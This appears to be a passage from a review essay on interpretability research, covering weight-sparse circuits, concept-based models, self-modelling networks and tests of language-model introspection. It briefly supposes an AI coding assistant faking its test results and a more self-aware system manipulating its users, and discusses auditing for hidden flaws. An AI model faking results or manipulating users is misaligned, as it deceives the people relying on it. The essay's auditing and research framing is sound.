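A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes two values. A "quote detector" neuron is positive for both kinds of mark. A "quote type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
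2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector to decide where to look, so most of its attention goes to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the quote type from there. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

Suppose the head's attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other positions. Softmax then gives the mark a weight of $e^5/(e^5+10)\approx 0.94$, so if the quote type is +1 or −1, the head copies +0.94 or −0.94.

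The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of these parts are therefore probably used in other computations too, and the team found that not every node had a single meaning across all the training data.

A circuit for nested lists provides stronger evidence of understanding, because researchers used it to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and one would give 0.1. But two in 40 tokens would give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When tested, the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

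### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one of three tasks the advantage was slight and some sparse models had none. Drori then made up a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

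Some circuits also failed on new prompts that the full model could handle. For example, "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's, but the two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on about 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Yet many of the circuits that did well on mixed-gender prompts gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender ones.

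One commenter suggested that the search can switch off nodes whose effects normally cancel, producing behaviour the full model doesn't have. Running the unwanted nodes at random strengths, as parameter decomposition does, would make this harder. Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero, while OpenAI's team set them to their averages. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but even the pronoun task then needed about 100 nodes. I trust the bracket circuit more than most because its predictions held in the full model.

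Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and the weight could have at most 25% of its effect elsewhere. The rule also had to hold up on new text.

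In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed. In a comparison of two models with the same architecture and training text, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description, including about three quarters of the most influential ones. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does.

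### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need far too much computation to replace ordinary ones, taking 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't fit this pattern. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

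Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made models more capable and easier to interpret. But the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge a year later. Kimi K3 uses more than a thousand times that many weights on every token.

To study ordinary models, OpenAI's team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one that was already trained, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. The training rewarded accurate translation and also rewarded matching the dense model's usual predictions when a run started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other. The researchers then changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and sent the change across a bridge, which made the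 dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

This is good evidence that the bridge found a direction the dense model uses, but not that the two models follow the same steps. The dense model also had only four layers. Bridging a frontier model on all its training text would take too much compute, so the team suggests covering only a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception. An auditor would then have to know which inputs to include.

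Ordinary networks may also be sparser than they look. In a trained transformer described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01. Researchers had to measure the weights' effects to choose which to remove, because helpful and harmful weights came in all sizes.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the 8 most active can write to the residual stream on each token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted 87% of the time whether the neuron would be active on a passage. For neurons in an ordinary model with about the same loss, it was right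 about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The sparse model's circuits for single predictions had a median of 12 neurons.

The researchers trained 35 models to measure the cost. The loss was roughly

$$1.70\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per dimension of the stream and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. The gap to an ordinary model was larger, since the one with matching loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer.

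Korznikov and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models already add many neurons with little extra computation. Those models do this by not running most of their neurons, whereas this design has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the top 8. This design also leaves attention unchanged.

For now, such a model may be most useful for testing other methods, because researchers know which directions its neurons write. A transcoder trained on one layer recovered these directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. This supports using transcoders to trace circuits, at least in a small model whose computation is sparse.

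### Steerling's named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a much larger readable model, with 8 billion weights, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens a block at a time. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how the company compiled more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and automatically labelled the training text with them.

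Just before the unembedding matrix, Steerling splits its internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

Each $K_i$ is the direction of a named concept and $k_i$ is its activation. The $U_j$ are directions for unnamed concepts that the model learns, about three times as many as the named ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the unembedding is linear, each token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions. The sum is exact only because $\varepsilon$ absorbs any error, as error nodes do in an attribution graph.

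Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 87.6% for Steerling, but this includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the model's output comes from named ones. If named concepts added 1 point to a token's score, unnamed concepts added 6 and the remainder added 1, the concept contribution would be $7/8=87.5\%$, although named concepts supplied only an eighth of the score. Even a named concept may carry information that its name doesn't convey, for example if "sports" also encodes gender.

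The bigger limitation is that all of this happens after the last layer. The layers below are an ordinary transformer, and Guide Labs doesn't claim to explain its neurons or attention heads. If Steerling answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the breakdown might show that a concept for Texan cities favoured "Austin", but not whether the model had first identified the state as Texas.

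Adding concept parts to a model seems to reduce its performance only modestly. Steerling scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept parts. In controlled experiments, the company added these parts to otherwise identical models and found a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. But the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling's computing. The trend is also harder to interpret because the concept parts made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling.

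The company tried removing $\varepsilon$, the last part of the computation not covered by concepts, so that every prediction had to pass through them. Even with unnamed concepts allowed, capability fell enough that the company put $\varepsilon$ back.

Having a named direction for a concept didn't guarantee control over that concept. Late in pretraining, steering with Steerling's own concept directions brought out the desired concept slightly more strongly than a prompt did, but text quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97 on a two-point scale. For about a third of the concepts, steering had no effect at any strength. The company then added training to make the model respond to steering.

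### InceptionV1 and ordinary progress

Neurons may also become easier to interpret without anyone aiming for it. In the original InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99–100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

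Making this network readable doesn't seem to have made it less capable. It is less clear whether the same is true of language models. A classifier's last layer helps choose among fixed categories, so neurons that match recognisable objects are useful there. A language model also relies on attention, which readable neurons don't explain. Cammarata's 90% estimate for neurons in Qwen3-32B is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

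The ordinary model that Korznikov and colleagues used for comparison is a reason for doubt, because descriptions of its neurons did little better than guessing even though it has some modern components. But the model is tiny, and the descriptions came from GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards. A better test would train pairs of language models that differ only in the architectural changes and have people rate their neurons without knowing which model each neuron came from, as Anthropic did with SoLU.

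## Networks trained to model themselves

An explicit self-model is a part of a network, or a training objective, dedicated to predicting the network's own internal states. Researchers have used self-models to try to predict a network's activations, its attention, or how its output changes when one of its parts stops working. Ordinary language models can sometimes answer questions about themselves, but they have no part built for the purpose.

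Researchers usually train a self-model along with the network it predicts, so the network can change in ways that make it easier to predict. They hope that a network trained to be predictable will also be easier to inspect.

### Simple, predictable or explainable

"More transparent" can mean three things here. The network may be simpler by some mathematical measure, such as how many of its weights matter. It may be easier for another network to predict. Or it may be easier for a person to explain.

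A network can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, rotating the residual stream and the matrices that use it doesn't make the network more complex, and another network can predict the rotated vectors just as accurately. But if one number in the stream had depended only on legal language, it would now depend on many other things too, and a person would find it harder to interpret.

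The published experiments measure how simple and predictable self-modeling networks are, but an auditor who wants to know why a coding assistant faked its test results needs a network that people can explain.

### Predicting activations while classifying

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small classifiers with an extra job. A journal of the Royal Society published a later version of the study in 2026. The final layer of each network had to output both the class of the input and a guess at the activations in an earlier part of the network. Training minimised the loss

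$$\mathcal{L}=w_c L_c+\frac{w_s}{n}\,\lVert \hat{a}-a\rVert^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ is the list of $n$ activations to predict, $\hat{a}$ is the guess, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of the two jobs. Both $\hat{a}$ and $a$ depend on the network's weights. Training can therefore reduce the second term by improving the guess or by making the activations easier to guess.

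| Task | Network | What it predicts | Settings for $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | The hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| Classifying small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an added hidden layer of 2,000 units | The added layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | Word vectors and a hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100, 500 |

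The team trained each version ten times and compared it with the same network without self-prediction. Before measuring complexity, they removed the self-prediction outputs so that the networks had identical structures.

One of their two measures of complexity was the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that more weights are close to zero, so the layer can practically ignore some of its inputs.

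The other was the real log canonical threshold, which roughly counts how many weights the task constrains, so a lower threshold means a simpler solution. For small $\varepsilon$, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold. For a network with two weights and the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, these settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, then $w_2$ can take any nearby value, the area is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$.

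On the digit task, self-prediction narrowed the distribution of weights, and a higher $w_s$ usually narrowed it further. Self-prediction also lowered the threshold, with larger drops at higher $w_s$. Accuracy stayed close to its baseline of nearly 100%, except in networks with 64 or 128 hidden units at $w_s$ of 20 or 50. These networks often failed to learn the digits at all, which made their threshold estimates meaningless.

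On photographs, the threshold again fell steadily as $w_s$ rose. The weight distribution was narrower than in the baseline at every setting, but raising $w_s$ did not consistently narrow it further. Accuracy did not improve. On film reviews, the threshold and the width of the weight distribution both fell at $w_s=100$ and fell further at 500, and accuracy rose slightly.

This is fairly good evidence that self-prediction makes small networks simpler by these two measures. The threshold is the less certain measure because nobody can calculate it exactly for networks like these. Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by sampling random weight settings near the trained ones, and they chose the sampler's settings partly by judging whether its curves looked right. Random error is unlikely to produce such consistent trends, but an error that depended on the size of the weights might.

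### Shrinking the target

A network trained to predict its own activations can lower its squared error by shrinking those activations, so a lower error alone doesn't show that its self-knowledge has improved. If a neuron has activations of 0 and 4 on two inputs and the network predicts 1 and 3, the mean squared error is 1. Halving both the activations and the predictions cuts the error to 0.25, even though the predictions are no more accurate relative to the size of the activations.

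| | Activations | Guesses | Mean squared error | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Halved | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25 | 25% |

If a network is trained to predict the activations of one of its own layers, halving both the activations and the predictions cuts the squared error to a quarter, although the predictions are no better relative to their targets. If the neurons use ReLU, training can do this without changing any classifications, by halving the weights and biases that feed the layer and doubling the weights applied to its output. This lowers the loss without helping anyone understand the network.

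A commenter on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the team's own post about the study, described an extreme case in which the network always guesses zero and training makes the activations tiny. The self-prediction term would then be an ordinary penalty on large activations, and the network would have no self-model. The commenter asked whether such a penalty would reduce complexity as much on its own. The team replied that their loss depends on how the activations vary together as well as on their size, but they agreed that the comparison was a great idea and said they would run it.

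The 2024 paper doesn't include this control. Another commenter pointed out that it also doesn't report how accurately the networks predicted themselves. The share of variance left unexplained would have been the more useful figure, because shrinking the activations doesn't change it.

The team's complexity measures rule out the simplest version of the shrinking explanation. If a network halved its activations and doubled its final weights to compensate, those weights would be more spread out, but the team found them less spread out. In theory, this rescaling also wouldn't change the threshold.

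But smaller activations could also narrow the weights by slowing down training. Ordinary gradient descent corrects each final-layer weight in proportion to the activation that weight multiplies, so smaller activations would make the weights grow less in a fixed number of steps. The digit and review networks used this kind of training. The photograph networks used Adam, which largely cancels out differences in the size of the corrections, and they were the ones in which a higher $w_s$ didn't reliably narrow the weights. That fits the explanation, though the photograph networks also differed in other ways.

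### Copying the answer

Copying is another way to get a low error without learning much. In the digit networks, the layer that makes the guess receives the very activations it has to guess. If $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into guesses and $b$ is an offset, the self-prediction error is

$$\lVert (W-I)\,a+b\rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With $W=I$ and $b=0$, the layer copies its input and the error is zero.

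The team reports that $W$ moved towards the identity during training but that $W-I$ never approached zero. They conclude that the networks did more than copy, and attribute the gap to training settling into local optima.

This explanation is doubtful. For a fixed set of activations, collected as the columns of a matrix $A$, and with $b=0$, the gradient of the error with respect to $W$ is $2(W-I)AA^{\top}$. This is zero only when $(W-I)A=0$, which means that every guess is perfect, so there are no inferior local optima. Training may have stopped too early. Or the activations may have no component in some directions, in which case $W-I$ can be large in those directions even if $W$ copies the activations nearly perfectly.

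The team saw similar effects when networks predicted earlier layers, where copying should be harder. But an auditor can already record the activations, so a self-model that only copies them provides no new information.

Another objection is that self-prediction may work by using up spare capacity. The digit task is so easy that even a small network has capacity left over for self-prediction. One commenter expected that on harder tasks, the largest $w_s$ a network could tolerate would shrink towards zero. The failures of the smallest networks fit this prediction. The slight improvement on film reviews counts against it, but that task is also easy by current standards.

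### Attention schema theory

Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist and one of the researchers on the self-prediction study, is best known for attention schema theory. The brain keeps a simplified model of the body, called the body schema, which helps it control movement. According to the theory, the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, and uses it to control attention. The theory also offers an account of consciousness, proposing that what people are aware of draws on this schema.

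*Social Neuro AI* (2021) predicts that an agent without an attention schema can still pay attention, but controls it less well and so performs worse. It also predicts that a schema helps an agent model the attention of others, because the brain is thought to use the same machinery to model its own attention and theirs.

Simulations offer some support for the first prediction. In earlier work, agents needed an attention schema to track and catch a ball in a noisy environment. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) found that the schema was most useful at intermediate levels of noise, and that a network with some additional resources can develop one during training without designers building it in. This complicates any comparison with standard networks, since a network without a built-in self-model may have learned one anyway.

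To test the second prediction, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, trained groups of agents on tasks that required coordination. In their preliminary results, the best agents used an attention schema as an internal controller with a memory of previous steps. Better coordination could mean that the agents understood one another better, or that each became easier to understand.

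### Recognising another network's attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tried to distinguish between these two possibilities in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, using small vision transformers with a single block of six attention heads. Transformer attention is very different from human attention, but they argue that both select which information influences behaviour.

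Each network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some also had an attention schema, adapted from Liu's design, that took the result of the network's attention as input. One set of the schema's layers predicted the final attention pattern, and another produced a mask of zeros and ones that switched off some of the original attention scores. Classification made up 95% of the training loss, and attention prediction made up the other 5%.

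The main experiment had four steps:

1. A "sender" network classified 730 pictures, and the researchers saved the attention scores from three of its heads.
2. They made a scrambled copy of each set of scores.
3. They took a "receiver" network that had already learned a different picture task, froze all of it except the final classification layers, and trained those layers to tell real attention from scrambled attention.
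4. They tested the receiver on 146 new examples, half of them scrambled.

They ran every combination of sender and receiver, with 27 measurements for each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, while giving the receiver one raised it by about 6. So the schema mainly made a network's attention easier to recognise, and did much less to help it recognise the attention of others.

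The schema did not significantly change accuracy on the original pictures or on a second picture task the networks learned afterwards. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to attention and doesn't come from the schema networks' extra complexity. These null results are weaker evidence than the main finding, because the tests had little power to detect a modest difference.

The mask is a more serious problem. Senders with a schema passed on their attention scores after the mask had set some to zero, whereas the other senders passed on raw scores. If the mask tends to zero the same positions across pictures, scrambling moves the zeros from their usual places. A receiver could learn to spot this even if the sender were no more predictable in other ways. The experiment needed another group of senders that used the mask but were not trained to predict their own attention.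 Without that group, it is unclear whether self-modelling or sparse attention produced the 22 points.

Even without this problem, the receiver only had to recognise whether a pattern was real. It didn't have to predict the attention scores or explain why the sender attended to one part of the picture over another.

### Two networks colouring a picture

The same researchers also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. On each turn, both chose pixels without knowing the other's choice, and they shared the reward

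$$R=\frac{0.5\,n_{\text{new}}}{1+1.7\,n_{\text{overlap}}},$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ counts newly coloured pixels and $n_{\text{overlap}}$ counts pixels that both networks chose on that turn. Colouring 100 new pixels earns 50 points without any overlap but only about 2.8 points with an overlap of 10, so predicting the partner's choices is valuable.

Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs in which neither did. Average overlap was 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels respectively. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more as training went on. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the partner had learned to predict the schema network. A simpler possibility is that a network that colours very little is easy to avoid. The schema may have made these networks safer to work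 with by reducing how much they coloured, without making their choices more predictable.

Graziano worked on both this study and the one on self-prediction, and the company AE Studio funded both. The studies support each other to some extent, but neither is an independent replication of the other.

### Attention schemas in larger networks

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, tested a different kind of attention schema on more tasks and in a larger network. Their module compresses a transformer's attention scores into codes from a learned list, called a codebook. It then reconstructs the scores from those codes and adds the result to the original scores. Like the digit networks, the module receives the values it has to reproduce, but it can't copy them directly because they must pass through the codebook.

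The module usually improved accuracy. In a test where networks had to answer one of two questions about the same simple images, it raised accuracy from 78.7% to 96.7%. On photographs altered to fool a classifier, the module helped against one method of attack on all four sets of images, but against another it made the network less accurate on CIFAR-10 at every attack strength tested.

In their language experiments, Saxena and colleagues added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another rose from 58.7% to 62.4%, but the gain in rating how similar two sentences are could easily be due to chance. The comparison seems to have favoured the module because, according to the paper's description, the standard model's last layer restarted from random weights while the model with the module kept its pretrained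 ones.

The codebook may be the most useful part for transparency, since a person could study a limited list of codes more easily than raw attention scores. The researchers only counted how often the network used each code, and found that usage differed between everyday objects and house numbers but not significantly between eight eye diseases. They didn't test whether a person could state what any code meant, or whether changing a code affected the answer predictably.

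DistilBERT has about 66 million weights, so Kimi K3 is more than 40,000 times as large. No one seems to have published a test of an explicit self-model in a network near frontier scale.

### Learning from self-inflicted damage

A self-model that predicts what would happen if part of the network failed comes closer to what interpretability researchers try to learn from ablation. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, calls this idea self-interventional learning. The system disables some of its own components, records how much its output changes, and trains a predictor on the results. The predictor then has to estimate the effects of changes the system has never tried.

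The main experiments used an artificial network with 24 components, whose roles Tomaszewski had fixed in advance and hidden from the predictor. Some components were critical on their own. Others came in redundant pairs, where either could do the job alone, or in complementary pairs, where both had to work. If $C(i)$ is the change in output after disabling component $i$, the interaction between two components is

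$$J_{ij}=C(i,j)-C(i)-C(j).$$

Suppose disabling either of two redundant components changes the output by 0.01, but disabling both changes it by 0.30. Then $J=0.28$. For a complementary pair, disabling either one might change the output by 0.20, and disabling both might change it by the same amount, so $J=-0.20$.

Ordinary ablation handles redundant pairs poorly because each component looks unimportant when researchers remove it alone. The predictor got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18% of complementary pairs.

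As the number of pairs the system had tested rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error on untested pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015. The error rose to 0.074 when Tomaszewski shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the right pairs, which shows that the predictor had learned something specific about this network.

However, the predictor was often less accurate than simple addition. In the first experiment, estimating the effect of disabling two components by adding their separate effects gave an average error of 0.004 on untested pairs, compared with 0.027 for the predictor. Most pairs didn't interact, so addition was nearly exact. On a set of pairs chosen because they did interact, the predictor did better, with an error of 0.028 compared with 0.054 for addition. Oddly, a version of the predictor trained without any pairs had an even lower error on that set, at 0.021.

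The predictor also helped the system choose which pair of components to switch off with the least damage. Its choices were clearly better than random ones, but not significantly better than those made by addition.

Tomaszewski had earlier tried a related method for repairing damaged image classifiers. On pictures of clothing, it beat a direct search with the same budget by 0.55 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, across 82 runs, its advantage was 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, beat the method by 4.4 points on that dataset.

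It is debatable whether this is a network modelling itself. In the later experiments on the artificial network, the predictor was a set of regression trees, a standard statistical tool separate from the network. An outside researcher could run the same procedure on any network. Tomaszewski also notes that a self-model can be useful for prediction without being meaningful to people.

The method would be hard to scale up as it stands. Twenty-four components form 276 pairs, so 56 experiments cover about a fifth of them. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs, and testing the same share would take 21 billion experiments. Using larger components would reduce the number of experiments, but each component would be harder to describe.

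### Would a self-model help an auditor?

Self-models are appealing partly because they are easy to add. Developers need only an extra output and another term in the loss. They don't have to name concepts in advance, as Guide Labs did for Steerling, or hold most weights at zero, as OpenAI did for its sparse models. According to the self-prediction study, this makes the method highly scalable in theory, and it seems to do little harm to performance. The study also suggests that simpler models may be easier to interpret. If so, a dictionary trained on a self-predicting network should reconstruct its activations with less error, or the network's circuits should need fewer parts. Researchers could check both with existing tools.

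Auditors could also use a self-model to learn things they would otherwise have to discover one ablation at a time. For example, a reliable list of redundant parts would help them interpret ablations that have no effect. A large gap between a network's predicted and actual activations might also indicate that the network is in an unusual state, although none of these studies tested this.

The objections are stronger when the aim is to find hidden problems. A self-model can be wrong on the rare prompt where a model misbehaves, even if its average error is low. It can also be incomplete. The digit networks predicted only one layer, and Tomaszewski's predictor missed one of the main ways that components interact. An auditor who relied on either would need another method to find what was missing.

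A network's model of itself may be as hard to read as the rest of the network. A network that predicts 512 of its own activations outputs 512 unlabelled numbers, so an auditor still has to work out what they represent. If the prediction comes from a complicated set of layers, the auditor has to interpret those layers too.

Training for predictability could make some computation harder to find, as SoLU may have done. A network that has to keep one layer predictable might move irregular computation to layers the self-model doesn't cover. Nobody has tested for this in self-predicting networks.

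The self-prediction study describes two other risks. Greater self-awareness might make a system better at manipulating its users. And if attention schema theory is right about consciousness, building attention schemas into capable models could create systems whose welfare matters.

### A fair comparison with a standard transformer

To find out whether self-modelling makes language models more transparent, researchers would have to train several transformers with the same design, data and computing budget, and compare them at similar levels of ability. Besides the self-predicting model and a standard one, they would need at least two controls:

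- **A model with a penalty on large activations**, set so that its activations end up the same size as those of the self-predicting model. This would show how much of the effect comes from shrinking.
- **A model that predicts the activations of a different, frozen network.** This would show whether any extra prediction task has the same effect.

If the self-model also masks attention, as in Farrell's experiment, another control should have the mask without the self-prediction.

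The complexity measures that Premakumar's team used could test whether the self-predicting model is simpler. To test whether it is more predictable, researchers could use a separate network to predict its activations from the prompt or from earlier layers, and report the share of variance left unexplained. The prompts should include jailbreaks and other unusual text.

Testing whether people can explain the model better would take more work. Researchers could use blind ratings of neurons, as in the SoLU study, and compare the size of the circuits needed for the same tasks. They could also plant the same flaws in every model and count how many an auditor finds.

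No published study seems to have tested whether people can explain a self-modelling network better than one without self-modelling. Premakumar's team instead compared the complexity of non-transformer classifiers, Farrell's team tested whether one-block vision transformers could recognise each other's attention, and Saxena's team measured accuracy. Researchers could start with a small model like the five-layer story writer that Korznikov and colleagues trained, which would need only one extra output layer to predict its own activations.

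## What standard models can report about themselves

An explicit self-model is worth building only if it reveals more than an ordinary transformer can report about itself. That baseline is hard to measure because language models learn from text in which people describe their own thinking, so they can give a convincing account of a mental process whether or not it took place. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it described carrying the 1 in a sum.

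Researchers separate true reports from plausible guesses in two main ways. They can check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same record of that behaviour. If it doesn't, there is no reason to think it used private information. Or they can plant a known state in the activations and check whether the model's report changes to match.

### Predicting its own answers

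*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test of self-prediction. The researchers trained a language model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as what the third letter of its response to a prompt would be. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first. The first model's predictions were more accurate, and when the researchers modified its behaviour, its predictions changed too.

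The models may have this advantage only because they learned to rephrase the question, as a sceptic suggested in the comments on *llms can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the work. If asked for the third letter of the answer it would give, a model can silently work out the answer and read off the letter. The advantage is still real, because outsiders can't do that without running the model. But auditors can run the model, and this kind of self-prediction doesn't help them find out why the model gives that answer.

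Another weakness, according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), is that models with different training data may behave differently, so each could predict itself better than other models can without any introspection. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical tracked the probabilities they assigned to those sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

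Later results are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as the other model did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment in which models guessed their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) no better than they guessed other models'.

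Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented people, for example between condos or refrigerators. The team randomly set how much each person cared about five features and showed GPT-4o only the resulting choices. When asked how heavily it had weighted each feature, the trained model gave answers that had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, compared with only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to 0.74, even for kinds of choices left out of that training.

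GPT-4o may have relied on a stored description of its preferences instead of observing its decisions as it made them. Such a description could still help an auditor, but it could become false if later training changed the decisions but not the description.

### Injected thoughts

When researchers plant a state in a model, they can check the model's self-report against a known answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it replied to a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for the word. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one, while adding the word's vector to the residual stream.

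To count as a success, a response had to be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before naming the concept, because a model steered towards "dust" will probably start writing about dust and could then infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the public models never claimed to detect one, though their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Among the other public models, success didn't closely follow general ability. Base models, which have had only pretraining, often claimed injections that hadn't happened, and their correct answers never outnumbered these false alarms.

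Lindsey also tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes. They didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Most trials still failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model in one trial denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

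Another experiment tested whether models use their internal states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to reply with the out-of-place word "bread", and in its next turn the model called this an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations, not only the text, to judge whether it meant what it wrote. It also shows that such reports can easily be wrong, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

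### Detecting a disturbance or naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials. Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer, but it didn't correctly name more than 14% of the concepts at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

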